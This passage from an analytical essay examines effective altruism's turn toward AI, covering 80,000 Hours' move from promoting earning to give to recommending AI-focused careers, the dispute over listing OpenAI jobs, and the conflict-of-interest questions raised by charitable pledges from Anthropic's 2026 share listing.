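The views of prominent people make the movement's position even harder to identify. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, quotes a list by Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker, of influential people working on AI who have posted on the EA Forum and seem at least close to the movement. The list includes Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic; Jaime Sevilla, who supports faster AI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike (cited in *Compact*). Critics can pick names from this list to portray effective altruists either as reckless or as fanatical opponents of AI.

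Some of these people have more influence than an ordinary member. Karnofsky's decisions at Open Philanthropy, for example, shaped many other people's careers. That influence is a reason to hold him and the organisation responsible for those decisions, but it doesn't mean that someone who gives 10% of their salary to malaria charities and has never thought much about AI shares the beliefs behind them.

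### Leaving the name behind

MacAskill wanted the movement to give a clearer answer about AI. He had noticed two common attitudes. People heavily involved in AI safety tended to see effective altruism as a legacy movement that could fade now that their field had its own institutions, while others wanted to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist ones.

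He proposed a third course, in which effective altruists would make helping the world through the whole transition to AGI part of their identity. Besides stopping AI from escaping control, they would work on whether AIs can suffer, what character AIs should have, whether a small group could use AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He thought these problems were as important as technical alignment and far more neglected, since some employers by then offered safety researchers starting salaries of around $1 million a year, while hardly anyone was training people to work on the other problems.

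MacAskill gave rough targets for the plan. He suggested that at least 30% of what the movement teaches should cover causes outside AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health, and that about half of its public debate online should concern the transition. He wanted around 15% of its people to work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more. He said he did not want everyone to focus entirely on AI, and that people should still work out for themselves where they could do the most good.

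His proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruism is only a question. He answered that people who care about principles should change their priorities when the world changes, and he suspected that some were using principles as an excuse to keep their existing causes. That is fair, but a movement that defines itself by a mission would find it harder to drop that mission if the evidence turned against it. He admitted that the plan would also look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing one would matter more than everything else on his list. Even if everyone adopted the plan, the movement would have no policy on how fast AI should be developed, because someone who wants the transition to go well could try to delay it for decades or help a careful company lead it.

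Other members worried that the people working on AI were already leaving the movement. One complained on the EA Forum that many former effective altruists now called themselves "people working on AI safety", and that local groups were adopting neutral names. The writer accepted that this helped them build alliances, since a politician or engineer may care about AI without wanting to hear about veganism or giving away income. But the writer feared that they would stop comparing AI with other causes and eventually forget which dangers they had set out to prevent. Some people who had completed an introductory course on AI safety seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

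A reader who agreed described how this could happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence for later use until it was too late to use it. New staff hired for their connections might gradually change its purpose. Or its people might start seeking the respect of politicians and executives, which they could earn more easily by talking about jobs or China than about human extinction. These are plausible guesses, but neither the writer nor the reader counted how many organisations this had happened to.

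Pause campaigners have their own reasons to stay separate from the movement. Elmore wanted PauseAI to be open to everyone, and one Forum reader saw the separation as an advantage because people have many reasons to slow AI down that are unrelated to effective altruism.

Disagreement over who counts as an effective altruist makes members' opinions harder to measure. If people who work on AI safety stop using the name, future surveys of effective altruists may show less interest in AI even though nobody has changed their mind. Critics will probably keep counting them as part of the movement. Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student, according to Moore, but now distances himself from effective altruism. He and Elmore both want AI development to slow down, but a survey of self-described effective altruists would leave them out.

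## From earning to give to choosing a career

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate a large share of the income. For several years it was effective altruism's best-known advice, and it gave people no particular reason to work in AI. 80,000 Hours later advised most of its readers to choose direct work, which means doing good through the job itself, and it came to think that most of the best jobs were in AI, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If effective altruists had kept earning to give, critics who accuse them of speeding up AI could still object to how they used their money, but could cite fewer of them working at AI companies.

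### The banker and the aid worker

In 2011, 80,000 Hours ran a campaign called "Banker vs. Aid Worker". MacAskill went on BBC radio to argue that a banker who gives away much of a large salary can pay for several aid workers, and so does several times as much good as one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* (2011), the presenter, John Humphrys, objected that on this logic everyone should become a banker and nobody should work for a charity. 80,000 Hours said he had misunderstood the argument, which is about what one more person should do, given how many bankers and aid workers there already are.

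Just over 40 people had joined the group at the time, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011). The idea reached far more people through a 2013 Washington Post story about Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer scientist who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm so that he could give the money away. The Japan Times reprinted the story as *Join Wall Street, save the world* (2013).

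The case for earning to give relies heavily on replaceability, the idea that you make a difference only if your work would not have happened without you. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013) illustrates this with a woman who has had a heart attack. If someone trained in CPR is already treating her, you don't save her life by taking over. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if you turn one down, someone else will probably do nearly the same work. If you turn down a job at a bank, someone else will fill that too, but they are unlikely to donate the salary.

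In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate $100,000 of it, which would pay for two charity workers. As a donor, she can also pick the best charity she knows of and switch if she finds a better one. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and her replacement would save nine, taking the job saves only one more life a week.

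MacAskill then guesses, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good done in her charity job would have happened without her. Her donations therefore do

2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

times as much good as her own work would have done. The factor of ten accounts for most of this, and it applies only if she would otherwise have joined a mediocre charity. The table changes his assumptions one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

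| Assumption | Good done by donating, compared with working |
|---|---|
| MacAskill's figures | 40 times as much |
| She could work for one of the best charities herself | 4 times |
| Nobody else would do any good in her post | 2 times |
| She would do as much as three ordinary employees | Two-thirds as much |

The last row reflects an objection in *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*. Only about 1% of Americans earn around $500,000 a year. People who could do so in finance usually have skills that are useful elsewhere, so they might achieve more there than two or three average charity workers.

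Other critics worried about what the work would do to the donor. The columnist David Brooks thought that someone who cares most about dying children in Africa should probably go there instead of to Wall Street, and warned against turning yourself into a means to an end. 80,000 Hours replied that if Trigg stopped donating, hundreds of people would die of malaria, and that their lives are ends in themselves too. Humphrys expected idealistic young people to grow cynical. 80,000 Hours initially shared this worry, but now says it has seen many people keep donating for years.

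MacAskill's paper also defends taking a "morally controversial" job if it pays sufficiently more than a harmless one. His example is Sophie, an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would do the engineering anyway, so she harms people only if the company pollutes more with her than with her replacement. He excludes jobs such as hit man. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes an opposing view from Allen, a Wall Street veteran, who says the people who turned mortgages into securities could never have donated enough to undo the damage, which was "more than they have ever made". Allen is describing the harm done by a whole industry, while MacAskill asks what one employee adds to it. MacAskill's answer is less reassuring when a movement sends many people into the same industry.

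### What a charity would give up to have you

Suppose someone could donate $120,000 a year from a trading job, or work for the charity that would have received the money. The charity pays the same salary to whoever it hires, so the salary makes no difference. The person should join if

value of their work − value of the next-best candidate's work > $120,000 a year

where each value is the amount in donations that the charity would give up to have that person.

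The answer depends on the supply of money and people, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each year, the trader's work at the charity would add 200 healthy years to the lives of the people it helps. The next-best candidate would add 180 if many skilled people want the job, but only 50 if few do. An extra healthy year costs $1,000 when the charity is short of money and $5,000 when it has plenty, because by then it has already paid for its cheapest projects. The table shows what the trader's advantage over the other candidate is worth.

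| | Money is short | Money is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Many skilled applicants | $20,000: donate | $100,000: donate |
| Few skilled applicants | $150,000: join | $750,000: join |

When there are many applicants and plenty of money, the decision is close. If a healthy year of life cost more than $6,000, the trader should join even though the other candidate is nearly as good.

In 2013 MacAskill described charities as "people-rich but money-poor", the situation that most favours donating. When charities have plenty of money but too few people, the trader's advantage is worth more than six times the donation.

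The example leaves out two complications, both of which favour joining. The candidate who doesn't get the job may do something else useful. Donors can also be replaceable, as the EA Forum points out in its entry on replaceability. If a large foundation would have covered the charity's costs anyway, the trader's $120,000 only frees the foundation's money for whatever it would have funded next. MacAskill had assumed that hardly anyone would take Sophie's place as a donor. That was reasonable in 2013, but became less so as billionaires took an interest in the same charities.

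80,000 Hours' current advice, *Earning to give*, suggests asking charities directly: someone who could give $30,000 a year might ask whether a charity would prefer the money or an extra member of staff. This is a good test for someone with a job offer, but less useful for a student who doesn't yet know what they will be good at.

### The 2015 reversal

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. It asked four members of its team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should do so, if they were open to any career. Their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. It said the rest should mostly go into policy, research, entrepreneurship or direct work for valuable organisations.

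The main reason was that effective altruist organisations found it harder to recruit good people than to raise money. Some donors were already paying several salaries each. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was planning to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Even research on the responsible development of AI, which had been extremely obscure a couple of years earlier, had received millions of dollars from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

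80,000 Hours made an exception for people who thought the best cause was giving cash to the very poor. Cash programmes can use much more money without needing many more experts, so the share of people earning to give for them should be higher.

Wildeford (2015), then using the surname Hurford, disagreed in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn* and suggested a figure closer to 50%, perhaps even 80%. Wildeford argued that each employee of an effective altruist organisation creates many opportunities to donate. For example, a few researchers at a charity evaluator can find good uses for millions of dollars. If so, the movement needs many donors for each researcher, unless a billionaire provides the money.

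80,000 Hours soon had figures from one of the movement's EA Global conferences. Only 10% of attendees planned to earn to give as their long-term way of doing good, less than the 15% MacAskill had suggested in July. Organisations surveyed there said they were, on average, only slightly shorter of people than of money, which is weaker support for the new advice than the July post suggested. Conference attendees are also unusually involved in the movement, and someone quietly donating from a job in insurance may be less likely to attend.

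It is hard to say how the share has changed since, because the available figures measure different things. For example, not everyone who has taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge is earning to give, since a teacher can take the pledge without changing careers. 80,000 Hours defines earning to give as taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would and typically donating 20 to 50% of the salary.

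The shortage of people seemed to get worse as the money grew. *Is effective altruism growing?*, a Forum post from before FTX collapsed, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. It suggested that the surplus of money over good ways to spend it was larger than in 2015 because asset prices had risen and FTX had been founded.

### After FTX

After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours said it regretted having featured Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. 80,000 Hours (2023) reports that it became more sceptical of people who set out to get extremely rich in order to donate, put more emphasis on good character and accountability, and began checking its success stories more carefully. It also toned down its language about maximising, talking about doing more good instead of the most good.

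80,000 Hours now says that earning to give is not typically the best way to make an impact, though many people should consider it. It recommends only jobs that are harmless or beneficial, and says that doing harm "for the greater good" is almost never a good idea. This differs sharply from MacAskill's defence of the petrochemical engineer. FTX doesn't fully explain the change, since 80,000 Hours was already advising against seriously harmful careers in 2017.

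Its main example is now Jeff Kaufman, who earned about $250,000 as a software engineer at Google and gave away half. Over 13 years, he and his wife, Julia Wise, donated about $2 million, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. Kaufman estimates that this half saved about 200 people, at roughly $5,000 per life. In 2022 he left Google to work on a system that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics. The couple now give much less and expect to do most of their good through their work. Nobody knows yet how many lives the monitoring will save, if any. Many people who move from donating to direct work face similar uncertainty, especially in AI safety.

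### Putting AI first

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people on global health, farm animals, climate change and nuclear war. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) said that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours has since changed the wording on its website to "within the next decade". A footnote in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) explains that the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

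80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but said readers should not expect new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It admitted that its bet might fail and would leave other causes more neglected. It denied that its values had changed, and said it still didn't think everyone trying to do good should work on AI.

The job board changed more slowly, because adding a vacancy at a malaria charity takes little time. But in July 2026 it stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) says that AI had improved faster that year than the board's manager had expected. The manager accepted that work in the other fields was much more tractable, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this.

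Junior jobs in those fields stayed on the board, partly as training. Many global health and animal charities teach their staff to think in terms of probabilities and expected value, and the manager hoped that people who learned this would later work on AI. The charities might reasonably worry that such recruits would not stay long. The post acknowledges that 80,000 Hours values these jobs differently from the charities offering them, and it directs readers who disagree to other job boards.

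Since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had already been clicking only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, while 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs and 4% on a balance of the two. These figures are poor evidence of what effective altruists in general prefer, because 80,000 Hours had been promoting work on AI throughout that period and people who wanted other work may have gone elsewhere.

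### Jobs at the AI companies

80,000 Hours has long presented working for a company that builds AI as a serious option for people who want to work on AI safety, though not the only one. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, an early version of its advice, called this "an important career option to consider" but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton, who worked at 80,000 Hours, went further and wrote that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers because of its career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone later on.

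The advice has since become more cautious. Koehler (2024) explained on the Forum that the events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more worried about such jobs. The revised article, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, governance and information security. It says most other jobs, including sales, recruitment and fundraising, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leadership.

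The article also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you will do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, hiring you increases the harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people, in which case another applicant increases the amount of work done. MacAskill's paper also counted any extra pollution the engineer caused, but MacAskill thought there would probably be none, whereas 80,000 Hours expects a good hire to make a difference. The article adds that even if the same harm would happen without you, common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do it yourself.

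Critics said the job board did not live up to this caution. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained that some jobs listed at OpenAI and Anthropic looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that the board did not warn applicants about the companies' records.

The argument intensified in 2024, after OpenAI had used the threat of lost equity to stop departing employees from criticising it and several senior safety staff had resigned. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that effective altruists should stop sending the company free recruits. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need an unusually strong will and a plan for dealing with the company's culture, and that most people reached by a public job board would have neither.

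In the discussion of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, the job board's manager replied that he had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and had already cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. But he said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams to be "straightforward lies". Raemon answered that a company could call almost anything alignment research, and gave a 60% chance that one listed role was really about making models more capable.

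Another reader defended the listings, arguing that OpenAI would fill its jobs anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. This uses replaceability more carefully than the excuse 80,000 Hours rejects, because it assumes the next candidate would be about as skilled but less cautious. Raemon thought OpenAI gave cautious employees little chance to change anything and was good at steering capable people into harmful work. On that view, a recruit does slightly more harm than good, though Raemon thought the effect was realistically close to zero. The two mainly disagreed about how much one careful employee can achieve, a question that also divides Carlsmith and Elmore.

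Someone else asked who would hear about OpenAI's safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours, since anyone suited to the jobs would already know about them. A listing might therefore mainly persuade people who had doubts. If so, removing the listings would have done very little harm.

80,000 Hours kept the jobs listed but rewrote its disclaimers, which Raemon considered an improvement but not enough. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a post about its new video channel, later claimed to see dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and not just in safety. Conor Barnes, speaking for 80,000 Hours, told Miller that it does not list roles that advance frontier models' abilities. Some of this disagreement is about how to classify jobs, because a security engineer protects a model from theft but also helps the company sell it.

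### Where people went

80,000 Hours has a large audience. In 2024 it published nearly 5,500 vacancies on its job board, which received about 960,000 clicks, and it advised about 1,300 people individually. But 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that it knew of only 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through the board that year. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or about 430.

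80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025. It learned of 24 cases in which a search had some effect on who got the job. These cases are more informative than clicks because 80,000 Hours tried to identify hires that would not have happened otherwise.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that a later survey of 91 organisations found around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates came from the job board. These organisations benefit from the board, though those that found it useful may have been more willing to answer.

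These totals include jobs at many kinds of employers, fellowships and volunteer work, so they don't show how many people joined frontier AI companies. If, for example, a quarter of the people in the highest estimate for 2024 had joined one, that would be a little over 100 people, while the leading companies employed thousands. A much smaller number could have mattered more in 2022, when Anthropic was very small.

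Counting placements also misses people whose plans changed because of an article, a podcast or a conversation. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Its website features stories of people who changed their plans, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind. He and many of the others might well have gone into AI without its help.

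A person's first job may not show what they end up doing. The advice on frontier companies says that some of these companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. Finding out whether 80,000 Hours had supplied people who build AI or safety researchers would therefore require checking what its recruits were doing several years later.

### Why the advice changed

80,000 Hours has said that it was partly correcting a caricature of its advice. Earning to give was simple, memorable and controversial, so journalists kept writing about it, even though the organisation had always recommended policy and research too. But 80,000 Hours had contributed to the exaggeration. In the 2015 post, it admitted that it had "led with the idea of earning to give very heavily as a marketing strategy", and had once thought that a large proportion of people should earn to give. MacAskill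 himself had written an article with a headline advising readers who wanted to save the world to work on Wall Street.

The arrival of large donors explains more, since it fits the timing and is the reason 80,000 Hours emphasised in 2015. But if money had been the only consideration, the loss of FTX's billions should have made earning to give more attractive again. 80,000 Hours responded by giving less prominence to founding new projects, which need funding, but it also became warier of earning to give because it had seen how much harm an ambitious donor could do.

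Money is becoming plentiful again, as shares in AI companies make some people sympathetic to the movement rich. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* therefore advises people to start or join new organisations instead of earning to give. But in a June 2026 exchange under *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA*, Ariel Simnegar doubted that the new donors would give much to animal welfare or the interests of digital minds, so an ordinary donor might still make a large difference there. Sam Anschell expected more money for all the movement's main causes but agreed that earning to give wasn't necessarily the wrong choice.

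80,000 Hours moved towards AI in particular because it thought AI was the most important problem, and neither the press nor the donors can explain that choice. Critics say the move turned its careers service into a recruiting channel for AI companies, which partly describes what happened. For years 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at these companies to people who wanted to do good, and at one stage it recommended some jobs outside safety. In a footnote to its advice on AI companies, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky has ties to both Anthropic and its own largest funder, Coefficient Giving.

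There is much weaker evidence that the purpose was to supply AI companies with staff. The 2015 post recommended policy, research and charities, and did not mention jobs at AI companies. The current advice tells readers to avoid most jobs at those companies, lists government institutes and non-profits as alternatives, and urges anyone who does join to keep enough savings to quit.

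## Whether wealth from AI companies binds the movement

Critics doubt that effective altruism can oppose what AI companies do when it has donors whose wealth comes from them. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so effective altruists who joined to make AI safer now own part of the company. On 18 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Torres had warned in September that the listing would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Many of the shareholders have promised to give much of this wealth away, and some of it will probably go to groups that study, test and criticise AI companies.

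### What the founders and staff have promised

The largest promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders. They have "pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes", according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of that stake was worth $79 billion in October, at the last private price, and $112 billion at the listing price. But the filing also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom.

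About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated on 19 November, when the shares were at about $95, that employees had pledged $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion. Anthropic has some 5,300 employees, so the pledges average nearly $9 million per participant before the match, though early staff presumably account for most of the total.

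Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. The fund might support non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has made less secure.

The table gives the value of each promise on two dates. The figures for staff and the match are TechCrunch's estimate adjusted to the share price.

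| Promise | At $83 (listing price, 18 November 2026) | At $87.64 (closing price, 23 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $119 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $74 billion |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $21 billion |
| Company match | $46 billion | $49 billion |
| Together | About $250 billion | About $263 billion |

Very little of this wealth has reached a charity. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Many employees will also give through donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity and have no deadline for paying it out. Other shareholders bear part of the cost of this giving, and The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic recorded an expense for it in the figures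 it showed to prospective investors.

### How much may reach the movement's causes

The donors don't have to give any of this to causes that effective altruists favour. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that at least one Anthropic co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he wasn't an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, thinks Amodei and his sister Daniela are playing down their ties to the movement. Shultz also mentions reports that some employees plan to give to organisations close to it.

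In February 2026, when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, the online reference site Longterm Wiki estimated that $25–70 billion of wealth from the company would go to causes aligned with effective altruism, after allowing for risks such as broken pledges. It found strong documented ties to the movement for only two of the company's seven founders. The estimate may be too high. It put employees' donations at 6–11% of the company's value, but TechCrunch's later figures come to about 4%, even including matched donations.

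A rough calculation at the listing price gives a similar amount. If two founders with average holdings kept their pledges and gave all of that money to the movement's causes, they would contribute $32 billion. If half of the staff donations and the match also went to those causes, that would add $33 billion. If a quarter of the total went to work on AI over 20 years, AI groups would receive about $800 million a year, more than the $600 million Moore counted for all catastrophic risks in 2025. These proportions are guesses, but even much lower ones would make Anthropic's staff and founders some of the field's largest donors.

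The conflict that critics describe arises only when the money goes to groups that work on AI. GiveDirectly, for example, gives cash to poor households and doesn't evaluate AI companies, so an Anthropic donor has no evaluation to influence.

### From the share price to the verdict

Critics describe a loop in which successful AI companies make donors rich, the donors fund research, advocacy and testing, and the groups they fund then judge those companies. Bias could enter at each step without anyone acting in bad faith.

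The donors have a stake in Anthropic's success. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A pause would stop that work, so it would probably lower Anthropic's share price.

Pledging shares to charity reduces a founder's personal stake but gives them another reason to care about the share price. At the listing price, the average founder held about $20 billion in shares and had pledged $16 billion of that. If a pause halved the price, the founder would lose $2 billion and their charities would lose $8 billion, and an altruistic founder might mind the charities' loss more.

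The money still shouldn't decide whether someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously supports a pause. Halving all the promises in the table would cost charities about $125 billion. At $5,000 per life, that money could save 25 million people, though the number would be lower because the cheapest opportunities would run out. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average. On these figures, a pause would be worth the lost donations if it cut the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

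Bias is therefore more likely to affect what donors believe about a pause than how they weigh the money against it. Someone who doesn't want to believe a pause would work can find respectable arguments against it, such as that computing power would build up in the meantime and that China would be hard to monitor. People who own no shares reach the same conclusion, so a donor's opinion alone doesn't show bias. Amodei, one of the largest owners, has publicly asked for a slowdown, but he wants it to bind the whole industry. Mowshowitz says it is clear from the filing that Anthropic won't do most of it alone.

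Donors could also introduce bias through their choice of groups. Anthropic's employees share an office, friends and often the same advisers on giving. If most of them like research that helps the company build AI more safely, and few like campaigns to stop it from building AI, research groups will grow faster than campaign groups without anybody planning it. Coefficient Giving's record already fits this pattern. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, and it spent heavily on technical research but turned down Elmore's pause campaign in 2023. Donor bias could explain this, but so could grantmakers' sincere belief that a pause was unwise. The listing came too late to explain that decision, although the earlier investment might have influenced it.

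Recipients may then change what they say. A group hoping for a grant might soften a report on Anthropic or avoid a subject that would embarrass the company. Public evidence is thinnest on this point, and self-censorship leaves little trace. Hendrycks attacked utilitarians at AI companies even though Open Philanthropy had funded most of his Center's work, but he may be unusual.

The link between AI money and advocacy is easier to document. Canelakes reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That money supports regulation, but Anthropic may still prefer safeguards it can accept over an outright halt.

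### Two charges of closeness

On 19 November, the day trading began, Williams called for "humanists" to take over from effective altruists in leading opposition to the AI industry. Shareholdings could help explain the closeness to AI companies that he complains of, but not the openness to handing the future to AI. Some effective altruists would still think that AIs could be worthy successors to humans even if the whole movement sold its AI shares.

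Williams's argument about closeness also applies better to the movement's institutions than to its members. Many voters in Denkenberger's small poll wanted a pause, but an ordinary member can't give as much as someone with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's AI safety funding pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for an insular group around the tech industry, and has become "a playground and safety net" for privileged people. The article mentions that Manifund, a fundraising body linked to the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after FTX collapsed.

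According to Jacobin, Coefficient Giving spent nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants on long-term and existential risks, and about $150 million on global health and development. Moore's estimate for global health was more than twice as high. Both agree that catastrophic risks received the most, but the gap is much wider in Jacobin's figures. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, and GiveWell's grants go mostly to people who have never heard of effective altruism.

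Paying researchers who belong to the movement isn't necessarily self-dealing, since cancer charities also pay people who care about cancer. It would be a problem if funders preferred friends to better applicants from outside, or kept paying for work that achieved nothing. Jacobin argues that funders are paying for work that achieves nothing, on the grounds that nobody has a sound technical plan for safe AI.

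The article also says that a field whose leading company is worth $1.5 trillion can't be neglected. But investors bought Anthropic's shares mainly to make money, and little of what they paid will fund outside safety tests. Jacobin's better argument is that much technical safety research also makes models more capable. If so, a donor with AI shares could pay for safety research and then profit when it improves the product, an interest that a donor to malaria charities doesn't have.

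### The separate complaint about great wealth

Some critics object mainly to the size of the fortunes. The standfirst of the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) says Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. That complaint would apply equally to billionaires from any other industry. A conflict of interest is a different problem, because even a schoolteacher with $5,000 in Anthropic shares has a small one, despite having no power over public priorities.

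Gyauch-Lewis also accuses the elite of hoarding wealth. Giving away 80% of their shares would weaken that charge against the founders, but they haven't done so yet. Even if they do, they will keep about $4 billion each on average at the listing price. They will also keep control of the company. Sataua reports that they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and that a founder can give away 98% of their own shares and still help decide how to use those votes.

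*Effective Altruism's big payday*, an UnHerd column by the philosopher Stock (2026), combines the two complaints. Stock thinks utilitarians easily persuade themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good". She says the movement has already used earning to give as an excuse for mansions and luxury vegan restaurants, on the grounds that they attract more rich donors. The same habit could lead a shareholder to conclude that the world needs Anthropic to win. Other people also reason in ways that suit them, but utilitarians have more room to do so because their theory permits almost anything with good enough consequences.

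Stock also cites a former employee who remembers an Anthropic interviewer asking whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, then resigned before receiving any shares. If the company chose people partly for their willingness to give, its donors may think alike for reasons unrelated to the share price.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) warns that philanthropy can be "mere reputation laundering" and compares it to gas companies boasting about their work with conservationists. Large gifts to children or food banks could make the public trust Anthropic more without making its models any safer. This could happen even if the donors meant well and no AI safety group received any money.

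Amodei shares part of the worry about wealth. In January 2026 he wrote that the thing to fear was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His pledge would reduce the founders' fortunes, but they would still choose which public problems the money goes to. If the money were taxed instead, voters would choose, though they might spend less of it on malaria in Africa.

### Why recipients might take the money

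Owning shares in AI companies doesn't always stop donors from supporting campaigns that could lower the shares' value. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 and has supported PauseAI US. He was already rich from Skype when he invested and had feared AI for years, so he may not be typical of Anthropic's employees.

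Refusing the money would also have drawbacks. Suppose an organisation that tests AI models has a budget of $20 million, half of it donated by AI company staff. If it refused those donations and couldn't replace them, it might have to lay off half its researchers. It would be more independent but would run fewer tests, which a company with something to hide might prefer. The argument is weaker for an organisation that could replace the money within a year or two.

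Money with no connection to AI is also hard to find. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models. Ordinary pension savers own shares in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These stakes differ greatly in size, so a sensible rule would limit how much a group depends on any one company's success instead of excluding every donor with a stake in AI. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he sees a large role for medium-sized donors. Thousands of donors would help less if most of them worked for the same company.

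### Rules that limit the conflict

One existing safeguard is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's board. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it intends the trust to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", who should therefore not profit from putting the share price first. Mowshowitz notes, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

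The Public Benefit Fund has a narrower rule. Anthropic says the fund won't use its shares in the company for lobbying or political giving. The rule doesn't mention grants to groups that study or test AI models. Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, such a grant would come from the company under examination. When Anthropic releases the further details it has promised about the fund's governance, it could exclude such grants or let an outside panel decide on them.

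Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit, according to a spokesperson Pollard cites. That removes the most obvious motive for bias, but the non-profit still gains when Anthropic does. Moskovitz and Tuna also haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check which groups it supports.

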